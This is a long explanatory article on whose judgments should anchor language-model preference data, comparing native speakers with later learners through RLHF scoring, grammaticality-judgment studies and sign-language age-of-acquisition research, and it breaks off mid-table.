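# Native speakers, later learners and whose judgments should anchor preference data

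## What are annotators asked to judge, and what does it mean to anchor the data?

Preference data are records of which of two or more language model outputs people judged to be better. Developers use them to train models towards the answers people favour and to rank finished models. The annotators may have spoken the language of the outputs since birth, learned it at school, or learned it as adults after moving to another country. Whether that difference matters depends first on what they are asked to judge.

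### How a choice becomes a score

Training on preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which scores the quality of any reply with a single number. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its replies score higher. Annotators take no part in this last step, and their preferences influence the finished model through the reward model.

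For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, had two different models answer each one, and showed both replies to three to five annotators. Each annotator either rated one reply as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked neither as valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team then kept the three verdicts on each prompt that agreed best, discarded the prompt if even those were too far apart, and otherwise averaged them. This filtering is a problem for anyone studying annotators' backgrounds, because if one annotator in four disagrees with the others, that vote is dropped as an outlier, whether the annotator was careless or had a better command of the language and noticed something the others missed.

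Annotators can also rate each reply separately, say from 1 to 5. Lambert describes training on comparisons as the common practice, with ratings kept mostly as extra information. Developers often reduce even a graded comparison such as "much better" to a simple win before training. A win means only that annotators preferred one reply to the other, so the chosen reply may still be wrong.

The same judgments are also used to evaluate models. Visitors to Arena, a public website, compare two replies and vote for one or declare a tie, and the site ranks models by these votes. Much evaluation now relies on an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, while an automatic one costs less than a cent. But someone still has to check the LLM judge against human answers, and so has to decide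 whose answers to use.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score r and sets the probability that reply A wins a comparison with reply B at

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the votes most probable. In practice, developers do this by minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the votes. In RLHF, the scores come from a language model that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, and training adjusts this language model so that its scores fit the votes.

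Suppose that ten native speakers of English and ten people who learned it as adults compare the same two replies, and that eight of the native speakers and four of the later learners choose A. Reply A has 12 votes out of 20, so the best fit puts P at 0.6 and the difference rA − rB at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the project instead recruits ninety later learners who choose A at the same rate, the expected count for A is 8 + 36 = 44 votes out of 100, and the fitted difference becomes ln(0.44/0.56), or about −0.24. B now ranks above A only because the share of later learners has grown.

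The ranking can flip because the formula has no term for who cast each vote. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) observes that the plain form of the model treats all evaluators equally; extended versions give each annotator a separate reliability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many people's comparisons produces a score that depends on whom the project sampled and how it combined their answers, not a neutral "human preference". The score may not even describe any actual person's preferences. *PEBS* (2026) notes that when annotators use a 0–100 scale in different ways, the pooled reward model fits an average rater but no actual one.

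### What "better" covers

Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach Earth. Reply A is "Sunlight takes about eighteen minutes to get here, so you're always seeing the Sun as it was a little while ago." Reply B is "Light of Sun does its travel to Earth in about eight minutes, so we always see Sun as it was short time ago." The true figure is a little over eight minutes, so A is idiomatic but wrong by about ten minutes. B is correct, but it lacks several articles, and English speakers do not say that light "does its travel".

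An annotator who is asked which reply is better has to judge at least four things. A is clearly better on grammar and idiom. B is better on factual accuracy, but the annotator will notice only if they know the figure or look it up. The two are closer on clarity, since B is understandable but may need a second reading. The better tone depends on the audience. A is relaxed and B is rather stiff, and a child doing homework might want a different tone from an editor at a publishing house. The annotator weighs these privately, and the dataset records only the final preference.

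Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, ran an experiment close to this example. They had GPT-4 answer forty general questions in twelve versions, some with planted factual errors and some in imitation of a learner's English, and corrected the results by hand. Judges compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units. Among crowd workers in the United States, full-length answers with one minor factual error scored 1074, and correct answers with learners' grammatical mistakes scored 1015. That gap implies that the fluent answer with the error would win about 58% of the time. Twenty expert annotators also rated the answers with the error higher, 1137 to 1108, though they made only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was much wider, 1415 to 771.

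The two human groups disagreed when the factual errors were larger. The crowd workers rated answers with several major factual errors about the same as ungrammatical ones (1025 to 1015), while the experts preferred the ungrammatical but correct answers by 216 points. Wu and Aji chose the crowd workers by country and track record, and the experts by a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh factual accuracy against grammar, but not whether native speakers weigh them differently.

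Native speakers, too, can let one quality of a reply affect how they judge another. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used only native English speakers as annotators. One group rated the overall quality of replies, and another marked ten specific kinds of error in the same replies. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When the researchers paired a reply with the wrong prompt, annotators correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, though changing the prompt should not affect whether the reply's facts are true. They also missed more factual errors when a reply sounded assertive. Grammatical errors were too rare in these replies to show how heavily native speakers weigh them.

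*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a much larger collection of votes, has the same problem. It contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, and the researchers used a sample of about 5,000 to test which of nine qualities predicted the winner. Coherence and completeness mattered most, with fluency and factuality in the middle. The more grammatical answer did slightly worse, and the researchers suspect that the two candidates seldom differed in grammar. Replies as broken as B are probably rare in English by now, so general English datasets are a poor place to learn how annotators react to them.

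Tone can affect judgments of grammar too. *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022) cites an earlier finding that readers judged impolite messages ungrammatical when they were not. Wu and Aji tried to keep such judgments apart by asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4's judgments of accuracy improved markedly, but the crowd workers' did not improve significantly.

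### Who the annotators are

Age of acquisition is the age at which a person first had regular contact with a language. Researchers use it to group speakers and signers, although some dispute the whole notion of a native speaker.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Native speaker or signer | Has had contact with the language from birth; for signers, this usually means a deaf person with a deaf signing parent |
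| Early learner | First met the language in early childhood, but not at birth |
| Late learner | First met the language after early childhood |
| Second-language learner | Learned the language after acquiring another one normally |
| Late first-language learner | Had no fully accessible language until after infancy; usually a deaf person |
| Heritage speaker or signer | Grew up with a minority language at home and became dominant in the majority language |

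These labels overlap, and studies define them by different ages, so a result about late learners is hard to interpret without those ages. Zorzi, Giustolisi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reliability of the Notion of Native Signer and Its Risks*, count deaf signers as early learners if they were first exposed to a sign language between the ages of 1 and 5, and as late learners if between 6 and 15. In the earlier studies they review, the "late" group starts at age four in one case and nine in another, and some researchers call anyone exposed by age three a native signer.

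Two people who start learning a sign language at the same age may also differ in whether it is their first language. More than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025, *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*), and many of these children can neither fully perceive the speech around them nor see anyone sign. A deaf child who starts learning American Sign Language at twelve may therefore be learning a first language, while a hearing pupil who starts at the same age already has one. But a deaf late learner may already have a first language too. In *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012) concluded that their deaf participants who had learned British Sign Language after the age of eight appeared to have English as a first language.

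Heritage speakers are an awkward case when annotators are recruited by the language they acquired from birth. *Heritage Speakers as Part of the Native Language Continuum* argues that they are plainly native speakers by that test. The hearing children of deaf parents are in a similar position with sign language, and *Brazilian Bimodal Bilinguals as Heritage Signers* classes them as heritage signers. Yet in *Beyond age*, Prela, Dąbrowska and Llompart (2024) tested 31 heritage speakers of Greek living in English-speaking countries, nearly all of whom had heard Greek from birth. These speakers judged the grammar of Greek sentences about five standard deviations worse than monolingual Greeks of similar age and education, though in English they did as well as monolinguals. A recruitment form that asked only for "native speakers of Greek" would include them.

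Present proficiency therefore has to be measured separately, and self-ratings may not measure it well. Nielson and Mayberry studied 63 deaf signers who had started American Sign Language at ages from birth to fourteen. The signers rated their own comprehension at 8.8 out of 10 on average, and these ratings did not reliably differ with age of acquisition. Education is another separate factor. Prela and colleagues cite studies in which highly educated second-language learners outperformed native speakers with less schooling on tests of the native speakers' language.

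Subject knowledge is independent of language background. A retired physics teacher who learned English at thirty may spot the eighteen minutes in reply A at once and overlook the missing articles in B. A native speaker who edits novels may notice the articles and miss the eighteen minutes. Wang and colleagues matched annotators to tasks, requiring a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for code, and fluency for prompts in languages other than English. A person can be fluent in this sense regardless of when they learned the language.

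### Three ways to anchor

A group anchors preference data when a project uses that group's judgments as the reference for calibrating or scoring other annotators or an automatic judge. A group can become the anchor in three ways, and much depends on which one the project chooses. To illustrate this, suppose the invented pool of ten native speakers and ninety later learners compares the two replies about sunlight.

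If the project recruits only native speakers, eight of the ten choose A, and the fitted difference rises to ln 4, or about 1.39. The other ninety people never see the replies, so nobody can find out later that most of them would have chosen B. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for a dataset covering 47 language varieties, with native speakers recruited only from the region where people use each variety.

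The project can instead admit everybody and treat the native speakers' majority answer as the gold label, the answer the dataset counts as correct. Reply A then counts as correct, and the 54 later learners who chose B count as mistaken, even though B contains the right number. They may also lose the work if the project uses agreement with gold labels to decide whom to keep. A project can also choose who sets the gold labels by expertise rather than native-speaker status. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one or two expert annotators per language to give gold answers on part of the data. When they tested LLM judges, they used the experts' answers where available and averaged the ordinary annotators' ratings elsewhere. On the items with expert answers, a judge's score therefore depends on its agreement with one or two people.

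The third option keeps every vote but gives some more weight. If each native speaker's vote counts nine times, A receives 72 + 36 = 108 out of 180, and its share returns to 0.6. The factor of nine is arbitrary, and it gives native speakers more weight whether or not they judge well. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) instead estimate each annotator's reliability from the votes themselves. Weighting does preserve the original votes, so later users of the data can choose other weights.

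In each case, if annotators give only one overall verdict, a group chosen for its knowledge of idiomatic English also decides what counts as accurate. With separate questions, native speakers could anchor the judgments of idiom, and people who know some astronomy could anchor the judgment of the eight minutes. Whitehouse and colleagues asked separately about fluency, tone, local tone and local factual accuracy, but put all four questions to local native speakers. That is reasonable for facts about how a family prepares for a national holiday, but being a local native speaker would not help much in judging a claim about the speed of light.

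## How differently do native speakers and later learners judge sentences in a spoken language?

Native speakers are a good anchor for judgments of grammar and idiom only if they judge these better than later learners do. Linguists have compared the two groups since the 1980s, mostly with the grammaticality judgment task, in which participants hear or read one sentence at a time and say whether it is grammatical. Usually about half the sentences contain a deliberate error, such as the missing article in "Tom is reading book in the bathtub", so someone who accepts every sentence scores about 50%.

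The task is simpler than annotation. Participants know to look for errors, and each sentence is either right or wrong, whereas an annotator comparing two replies may care more about facts or tone. The scores therefore indicate which errors people can notice, but not how much those errors would affect their preferences.

### Starting age and the search for a cut-off

In the best-known study, from 1989, Johnson and Newport played recorded English sentences to 46 Korean and Chinese immigrants to the United States and to 23 native speakers. The native speakers judged 97% of the sentences correctly on average, and none scored below 96%. The 23 immigrants who had arrived at 17 or later averaged 74%. Among people who had arrived before 16, scores fell steeply with age of arrival (correlation −0.87), but among later arrivals the correlation was only −0.16. Johnson and Newport took this pattern as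 evidence of a critical period, a stretch of early life in which people learn languages best.

Later studies found similar scores among late arrivals. *The Robustness of Critical Period Effects in Second Language Acquisition* (DeKeyser, 2000) tested Hungarian immigrants and found that few who had come as adults scored as well as those who had come as children. The exceptions had a talent for analysing language. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* (Dąbrowska, Becker and Miorelli, 2020) compiled scores from four earlier studies that used much the same sentences, looking at people who had arrived between the ages of 17 and 45. The average scores ranged from 74% for Johnson and Newport's group to 86% for a group of Spanish speakers.

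Whether the decline has a sharp end point is harder to establish. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, re-analysed the judgments of Russian speakers who had emigrated to Israel or North America, comparing a straight line with a line that could bend at age 18. Birdsong (2018), in *Plasticity, Variability and Age in Second Language Acquisition and Bilingualism*, reports that each line explained more than 60% of the variation in both groups. The best-fitting line for the Israeli group did not bend, and the one for the North American group bent only slightly.

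Small samples are part of the problem. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition*, avoided this with an online quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect from their answers. People shared it widely, and 669,498 gave usable answers. When the researchers repeatedly drew samples from these answers of 69 people each, the number in Johnson and Newport's study, the difference between the two correlations varied so much that chance could account for all the conflicting results in the earlier literature.

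The researchers scored 95 items from the written quiz. Most asked for grammaticality judgments, and some asked people to match a sentence to a picture. The researchers counted an item only if at least 70% of native-speaking adults gave the same answer in each of thirteen varieties of English, from Scottish to Singaporean. In effect, the native speakers' majority answer was the gold label.

Hartshorne and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well people learn grammar at each age, which final scores alone cannot show. Suppose that the ability to learn grammar collapsed at 15 and that mastering a language took ten years. Someone who started at six would have only nine good years and would finish slightly short of native level, so a researcher who looked only at final scores might wrongly conclude that the ability declines from the age of five. To separate the two, the team modelled a person's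 grammatical proficiency g at age t as

g(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ E·r du),

where the integral runs from the age at which the person started English up to t. The learning rate r can change with age, and E allows for the fact that learners usually hear less English than monolinguals do. Proficiency climbs towards 1 as experience builds up. In the best fit, the learning rate stayed constant until 17.4 years and then declined.

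For annotation, people's final level matters more than how fast they learn. The team looked at 11,371 people who had at least thirty years' experience of English and had spent nearly all of that time in English-speaking countries. Their final level barely depended on starting age up to about 12, then fell by about 0.07 standard deviations for each additional year of starting age. Even people who learned English and another language from birth scored slightly below monolinguals, who kept improving until about age 30.

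In *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) disputed the single cut-off at age 17.4. They fitted the model to each type of learner separately and concluded that the cut-off was an artefact. A smooth decline fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people who had moved into an English-speaking environment early. A break fitted better only for people who had learned English outside English-speaking countries (at age 18.6) and for later immigrants (at age 19.0). They suggest that schooling explains these breaks, since many people's daily lives change at about that age.

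Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, defended the original result. They added more than 460,000 people, allowed the curve to take more shapes and gave harder questions their proper weight. Their four estimates of the age at which learning ability starts to decline ranged from 17.9 to 18.3, with margins of error of about a year. But they again fitted one learning curve to everybody, so the larger sample does not resolve the objection that different types of learner follow different curves. They also accept that education and social class may distort the result.

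Both sides agree that people who start later tend to reach a lower final level, and neither gives a recruiter much reason to treat someone who began at 13 as a different kind of judge from someone who began at 11. The effect of starting age also depends on the part of grammar. In *Age Effects in L2 Grammar Processing as Revealed by ERPs*, Meulman, Wieling and colleagues (2015) recorded the electrical brain responses of 66 Polish and Russian speakers as they listened to German sentences. The speakers had moved to Germany between the ages of 7 and 36. Their responses to errors in grammatical gender changed gradually with age of arrival, but their responses to errors in verb forms, which work much the same way in all three languages, did not. The study measured brain responses rather than judgments, but it suggests that sorting learners into "early" and "late" may not predict every kind of error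 they will miss.

Sounding like a native speaker is not a reliable guide either. Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam (2009) studied 195 Spanish speakers who had learned Swedish and thought they might pass for native. Native listeners accepted most of those who had begun before age 12, but only a small minority of those who had begun later. Forty-one of those accepted then took ten difficult tests. None of the late starters scored within the native range on all ten, and only a few of the early starters did. But the tests covered speech sounds as well as grammar, so someone could fail one and still judge written sentences well.

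### Functional and decorative grammar

Dąbrowska and colleagues suspected that the usual tests concentrate on what later learners find hardest. They distinguish "functional" grammar, which clearly affects meaning, from "decorative" grammar, which adds little to it. Word order is functional in "the dog bit the man", because swapping the nouns changes who bit whom. The -s in "she waits" is decorative, because "she" already shows that one person is waiting. So is the "at" in "they laughed at the clown", which a reader could easily supply. The difference is one of degree, since an article or a tense ending sometimes does change the meaning.

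To compare the two kinds of grammar in the same people, the researchers recruited 45 immersion learners, who had moved to an English-speaking country at 17 or later and stayed for at least three years. On average, they had arrived at 27 and stayed for 13 years. The researchers matched each immersion learner by age and education with one native speaker and one classroom learner, who had learned English at school and spent no more than six months in an English-speaking country.

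All 135 people took three tests online. First, they heard 80 sentences, each played twice, and judged each one. Half the sentences had errors, mostly in decorative grammar. Next, to test functional grammar, they read 80 other sentences and chose which of two pictures matched each one. Finally, they read the first 80 sentences and judged them again. The researchers counted a score as in the native range if it was within two standard deviations of the average for a larger group of 340 native speakers.

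| Test | Native speakers: share correct | Immersion learners: share correct | Classroom learners: share correct | Immersion learners in native range | Classroom learners in native range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sentences to pictures | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 82% | 91% |
| Written judgments | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 82% | 64% |
| Spoken judgments | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 47% | 33% |

The three groups were nearly equal at matching sentences to pictures but far apart at judging spoken sentences. Part of the spoken gap may come from hearing rather than grammar. The -s of "waits" or the "a" of "a book" lasts a fraction of a second, and a listener who misses the sound cannot judge whether it was there. Both groups of learners did about eight percentage points better when they read the sentences, while the native speakers gained less than one. Everyone had already heard the sentences by then,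 which may have helped a little.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the kind of grammar from the effect of the kind of test. The picture task offered two possible meanings and set no time limit, whereas the judgment tasks gave people about ten seconds to decide whether anything was wrong. Learners may be better at choosing between meanings than at finding errors, whatever the kind of grammar. The sample was also unusual, because most participants were taking an online linguistics course that Dąbrowska taught. Many of the learners' course posts were far from native-like, and the researchers put most of the learners at an upper-intermediate to advanced level. Learners can evidently recognise errors in a test and still make similar ones in their own writing.

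Dąbrowska and colleagues suggest several reasons why decorative grammar is hard for adults. The markers are short and unstressed, and context usually supplies their meaning. Adults may concentrate on getting a message across, while children also want to talk like the people around them. The first language also matters. Speakers of Chinese, which has no tense endings, find English tense harder to learn than speakers of languages that mark tense.

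### Missed errors or lenient judges?

A low score on errors can have two causes. The judge may not be able to tell good sentences from bad ones, or may be able to tell them apart but accept anything that looks doubtful. Psychologists measure sensitivity, the ability to separate good items from bad ones, with a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of good sentences accepted) − z(share of bad sentences accepted).

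The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, and a share of 0.84 becomes about 1. Someone who accepts good and bad sentences at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however lenient or strict they are.

In Dąbrowska and colleagues' spoken test, the native speakers accepted 0.95 of the good sentences and rejected 0.93 of the bad ones, which means that they accepted 0.07 of the bad ones. Their d′ is therefore z(0.95) − z(0.07) = 1.64 + 1.48, or about 3.1. The immersion learners accepted 0.87 of the good sentences and 0.23 of the bad ones, which gives 1.13 + 0.74, or about 1.9. The same calculation for the other averages gives these values:

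| Group and test | Good sentences accepted | Bad sentences rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, spoken | 0.95 | 0.93 | 3.1 |
| Immersion learners, spoken | 0.87 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| Classroom learners, spoken | 0.83 | 0.74 | 1.6 |
| Native speakers, written | 0.98 | 0.91 | 3.4 |
| Immersion learners, written | 0.96 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Classroom learners, written | 0.93 | 0.81 | 2.4 |

These figures are rough because they come from group averages, not from each person's answers. They are also sensitive to small changes in scores near the top of the scale. If the native speakers had accepted 0.97 of the good written sentences instead of 0.98, their d′ would drop from 3.4 to 3.2.

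The gap on the written items arose mainly because the immersion learners were worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and leniency explains little of it. Adding the two z-values instead of subtracting them shows how lenient a group was, with a positive sum meaning that it leaned towards answering "grammatical". The sum for the written items is 0.71 for the native speakers and 0.76 for the immersion learners, so both groups were a little too ready to accept sentences, to about the same degree.

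Leniency may play a larger part in another experiment. Cheng, Rothman and Cunnings (2022), in *Determiner-Number Specification and Non-Local Agreement Computation in L1 and L2 Processing*, tested 40 native speakers of English and 40 Chinese students in Britain who had started English between the ages of 4 and 14. They read sentences such as "The pictures of the lake is so beautiful" one word at a time and then judged whether each was acceptable. The students judged correct sentences as well as the native speakers did but caught fewer errors. They caught 73% against the native speakers' 88% in sentences that began with "the", and 81% against 93% in sentences that began with a word such as "these", which signals a plural. The students accepted 60% of the other sentences in the test, half of which were correct, and the native speakers accepted 53%. Both groups slowed down when they reached the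 wrong verb, which suggests that the students sometimes noticed a problem and accepted the sentence anyway.

The distinction between leniency and weak sensitivity matters for preference data because leniency does less harm in a comparison than in a rating. A lenient annotator who scores replies from 1 to 5 will push up every score. If the same annotator only chooses the better of two replies, the leniency applies to both and largely cancels out. Weak sensitivity still affects the choice, because an annotator who misses an error in one reply has no reason to prefer the other.

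### How much native speakers differ

Johnson and Newport's native speakers all scored 96% or more, but Dąbrowska and colleagues found much more variation with many of the same sentences. Their 45 matched native speakers ranged from 81% to 100% on the spoken test. Among the full 340, one person scored 54%, and the next lowest score was 80%. Dąbrowska and colleagues suspect that Johnson and Newport recruited their native speakers at a university, as they had done with the immigrants, and so tested only highly educated people.

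The share of learners "within the native range" therefore depends on which native speakers set the range. In Dąbrowska and colleagues' spoken test, the range began at 86%, and nearly half of the immersion learners reached it. Fewer would have if the range had begun at 96%. The sample probably understates the variation among native speakers, since it included nobody who had left school without a secondary diploma. In an earlier study that reflected the British population more closely, native speakers scored between 73% and 100% on the picture task, compared with 83% to 100% in this one.

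Education has its clearest effect on functional grammar. In an experiment that Dąbrowska and colleagues describe, people identified who was doing the action in sentences such as "The man bit the dog". Native speakers with little academic education were right for 65% of implausible active sentences and 36% of implausible passive ones. Later learners, including those with less education, scored almost perfectly. Some of the native speakers may have misunderstood the task and chosen whoever was more likely to do the action. But another study found a similar pattern with relative clauses. Highly educated native speakers scored 95%, highly educated learners 88% and less educated native speakers 71%, with individual scores in this last group ranging from 15% to 100%.

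These results concern complicated sentences and do not show that less educated native speakers overlook missing articles. But they suggest that if annotators must follow a dense legal explanation, a project should give more weight to their education, or better still their performance on a reading test, than to whether they are native speakers.

### Early exposure is not enough

People who arrive in a country young also tend to get more schooling in its language, make more friends who speak it natively and more often marry native speakers. Dąbrowska and colleagues argue that this makes it almost impossible to separate the effects of starting age and exposure. They estimate that a native speaker who hears English for eight hours a day has had about 87,600 hours of it by the age of 30. Their classroom learners had had about 2,220 hours of lessons on average, plus whatever English they met elsewhere.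 Flege (2019), in *A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning*, attributes the differences between early and late learners mainly to the amount and quality of the language they hear. Hartshorne and colleagues' model accounts for exposure only through the factor E, which has the same value for everyone in a group, so it cannot show whether starting age or exposure explains these differences.

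Heritage speakers help to separate the effects of starting age and exposure, because they start at birth but later hear less and less of the language. Prela and colleagues found that heritage speakers of Greek judged 68% of spoken Greek sentences correctly, compared with 92% for monolingual Greeks. Since half the sentences were grammatical, guessing would have produced about 50%. Individual scores ranged from 49% to 98%, and only 19% of the heritage speakers reached the native range.

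The same study included 35 Greeks who had moved to Britain at an average age of 28. They judged 69% of the English sentences correctly, compared with 83% for English monolinguals, and 34% of them reached the native range. The heritage speakers, despite being exposed to Greek from birth, were therefore further from the native average in Greek than the adult immigrants were in English. The immigrants had their first English lessons at about eight, so many of them would have been classed as early learners on a form that recorded only when people "started learning English".

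Heritage speakers do much better on some kinds of grammar. Di Pisa, Pereira Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Being a heritage speaker matters*, gave written Italian sentences to 54 heritage speakers in Germany and 40 Italians in Italy. They tested one kind of error, verbs that did not agree with their subjects, as in "I plays the guitar". The heritage speakers accepted 95% of the correct sentences and caught 90% of the errors after "I" and 85% of those after a noun such as "the journalist". The Italians in Italy scored 95% or more throughout. Italian children master verb agreement early, whereas Prela and colleagues chose structures they expected to challenge even monolinguals, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Heritage speakers with larger Italian vocabularies judged the sentences more accurately, so a short vocabulary test would give a project information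 that their childhood history does not.

All the later learners in these studies had at least acquired some other language normally in childhood, which many deaf signers have not.

### What to expect with written replies

Annotators usually read model outputs and can reread them, so the written results are the better guide. The d′ values can also be used to predict roughly how often annotators would pick the grammatical sentence from a pair that differs only in one error like those in the test. Under the usual assumptions, they should choose correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a share. That gives about 99% for native speakers, 97% for immersion learners and 95% for classroom learners.

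These percentages are probably too high for real annotation, where replies run to several paragraphs and annotators aren't told that one contains an error. The gap between the groups could also widen, because learners reading for content may pay even less attention to articles and endings. Still, going by these figures, experienced, well-educated learners would probably agree with native speakers most of the time about which reply is more grammatical. When they disagree, it should usually be because the learner missed a small error rather than misunderstood the reply.

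Native speakers and later learners may differ more on idiom than on grammar. Dąbrowska and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of native speakers with immersion learners who had arrived in Britain at 16 or later. The gap was smallest in understanding grammar, where 75% of the learners scored within the native range, and largest in knowing which words normally go together. Current models seldom make plain grammatical errors in English, so an English annotator is more likely to meet an odd choice of words. In languages that models write less well, grammatical details such as articles and word endings will matter more.

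If this holds for the two replies about sunlight, most experienced learners would understand both as well as native speakers do and would notice that reply B lacks several articles. Fewer would notice that "does its travel" is unidiomatic. Learners would therefore object to B less strongly than native speakers would, and more of them would choose it, whether or not they knew which figure was right.

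## What do signed languages add to the evidence on age of acquisition?

Hearing people who learn English at 20 already have a first language, so they cannot show what happens when someone learns a first language late. Among hearing people, that happens only to children who grow up in extreme isolation. The best-known case is Genie, who was 13 when she first had regular contact with English. She learned words better than grammar and had lasting trouble with some sentence structures. But as Cormier and colleagues point out, isolation like hers affects every part of a child's development, so nobody can tell how much of her difficulty came from the lack of language.

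Deaf people provide many more cases of late first-language learning, usually without the isolation from other people. A deaf child may have a close family and still meet no fully accessible language until school. *When timing is everything* uses this wide range of starting ages to examine whether the age at which a first language begins makes a difference. The answer matters to any project that asks signers to judge signed videos. Evidence from signers also helps separate the effect of starting age from that of practice, which is a problem in research on spoken languages because people who start early usually get more practice too.

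### A first language that starts late

The usual estimate that 5–10% of deaf babies have deaf signing parents comes from the United States. Zorzi and colleagues cite researchers who think it is too high for Australia and Europe, and in the Basque Country the share barely reaches 5%. Some deaf signing parents learned to sign late, so their children see non-native signing at home. These children end up signing better than their parents, but not quite like the children of native signers.

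The rest have hearing parents, whom doctors and teachers often advise to concentrate on speech. A few families learn to sign while the child is small. Most deaf children first see a sign language at preschool or school, and some only after leaving school.

When deaf people start learning a signed language, some already know a spoken language and others do not. In a 1993 experiment that shows how much this matters, Mayberry asked deaf adults to repeat long, complex sentences in American Sign Language (ASL). Three groups of nine had learned ASL as their first language, starting by age 3, between 5 and 8, or between 9 and 13. The later they had started, the worse they did. A fourth group of nine had started ASL between 8 and 15, but had grown up hearing and speaking English before becoming deaf between 8 and 12. They performed more like the first-language learners who had started between 5 and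 8 than like those who had started between 9 and 13.

People who learn their first language late also seem to learn later languages less well. In 2002, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi tested the English of deaf people who had signed from birth or soon after, and of hearing people who had grown up with another spoken language. Both groups did better than deaf people who had begun English between the ages of 6 and 13, in effect as a delayed first language.

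In 1989, Johnson and Newport described two versions of the critical period. In one, children lose the ability to learn language unless they use it, so a person who learned any language in time can still learn others well. In the other, the ability declines with age whatever the person has already learned. Mayberry's results fit the first version better. But the adult immigrants who fell short of native speakers in English all had a first language, so the first version cannot fully explain the effects of age.

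### Judging sentences in American and British Sign Language

Boudreault and Mayberry (2006) gave 30 deaf signers a grammaticality judgment task in ASL. Ten had signed from birth, ten had started between ages 5 and 7, and ten between 8 and 13. The test had 14 pairs of sentences for each of six types: simple sentences, negatives, questions, relative clauses, sentences with agreement verbs, and sentences with classifiers. One sentence in each pair had a part in the wrong place. An agreement verb moves between the points in space that stand for the people involved, so "I give you" and "you give me" move in opposite directions. A classifier is a handshape that represents a kind of thing, such as a person or a vehicle.

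The native signers judged 78% of the sentences correctly, the middle group 68% and the latest starters 59%, not far above chance. Relative clauses were hardest and negative sentences easiest, but starting age made about the same difference for every type. On most types, signers made more mistakes on the ungrammatical sentences, especially if they had not signed from birth. Part of the gap may therefore come from a greater readiness to accept sentences rather than a weaker ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical ones.

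Lack of practice does not explain the gap. The two groups who learned ASL later had used it for an average of 38 and 33 years, compared with 24 for the native signers. But they were nearly twenty years older than the native signers, which may have made a timed test harder for them.

Cormier and colleagues adapted the test to British Sign Language (BSL), which is unrelated to ASL. They recruited 10 native signers, 11 people who had started learning BSL between ages 2 and 8, and 9 who had started between 9 and 18. They controlled for participants' scores in English reading and non-verbal reasoning. Accuracy fell with starting age until about 8, with no reliable trend after that.

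Reading tests are the British study's main evidence that its late starters had English as a first language and learned BSL as a second. The late group had an average reading age of 13.4 years, compared with 10.7 for the early learners, and within the late group those who started BSL later tended to read better (correlation 0.64). Presumably, children who coped well with English stayed longer in schools that did not sign. Boudreault and Mayberry had excluded such people from their American study, where all participants reported that they had not successfully learned a spoken language before ASL and could not get through daily life on speech and lip-reading alone. The late group was therefore learning a first language in the American study and, probably, a second one in the British study.

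This explanation fits both results, but there is little evidence for it. If English had helped people learn BSL, we might expect better readers to judge BSL more accurately, but reading age did not predict accuracy. Even the late group read well below the usual adult level. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the late learners did. In the discussion, they do not differ significantly from the native signers, but in the conclusion they do less well. With only nine people in each group after one exclusion, a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

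A recruitment form for signers should ask both when they started to sign and how well they knew any earlier language. Someone who started BSL at 14 with good English may judge BSL sentences as well as someone who started at 7 with no earlier language.

### Smaller errors in Polish Sign Language

The American and British tests used obvious errors, such as the BSL equivalent of "Fifty smoke years ago, most men". Tomaszewski, Krzysztofiak and colleagues tested much subtler ones in *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* (2022). In one item, the sign for "mother" had one finger extended instead of two. In another, the sign for "just in case" was made with rounded lips instead of pursed ones. A third used the classifier for a person to describe a car arriving.

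They tested 60 deaf signers in three groups of 20. The participants could watch each item twice and take as long as they liked before deciding whether it was acceptable. These are the average scores as percentages, with the American results for comparison:

| Test | Native signers | Early learners | Late learners |
|---|---|---|---|
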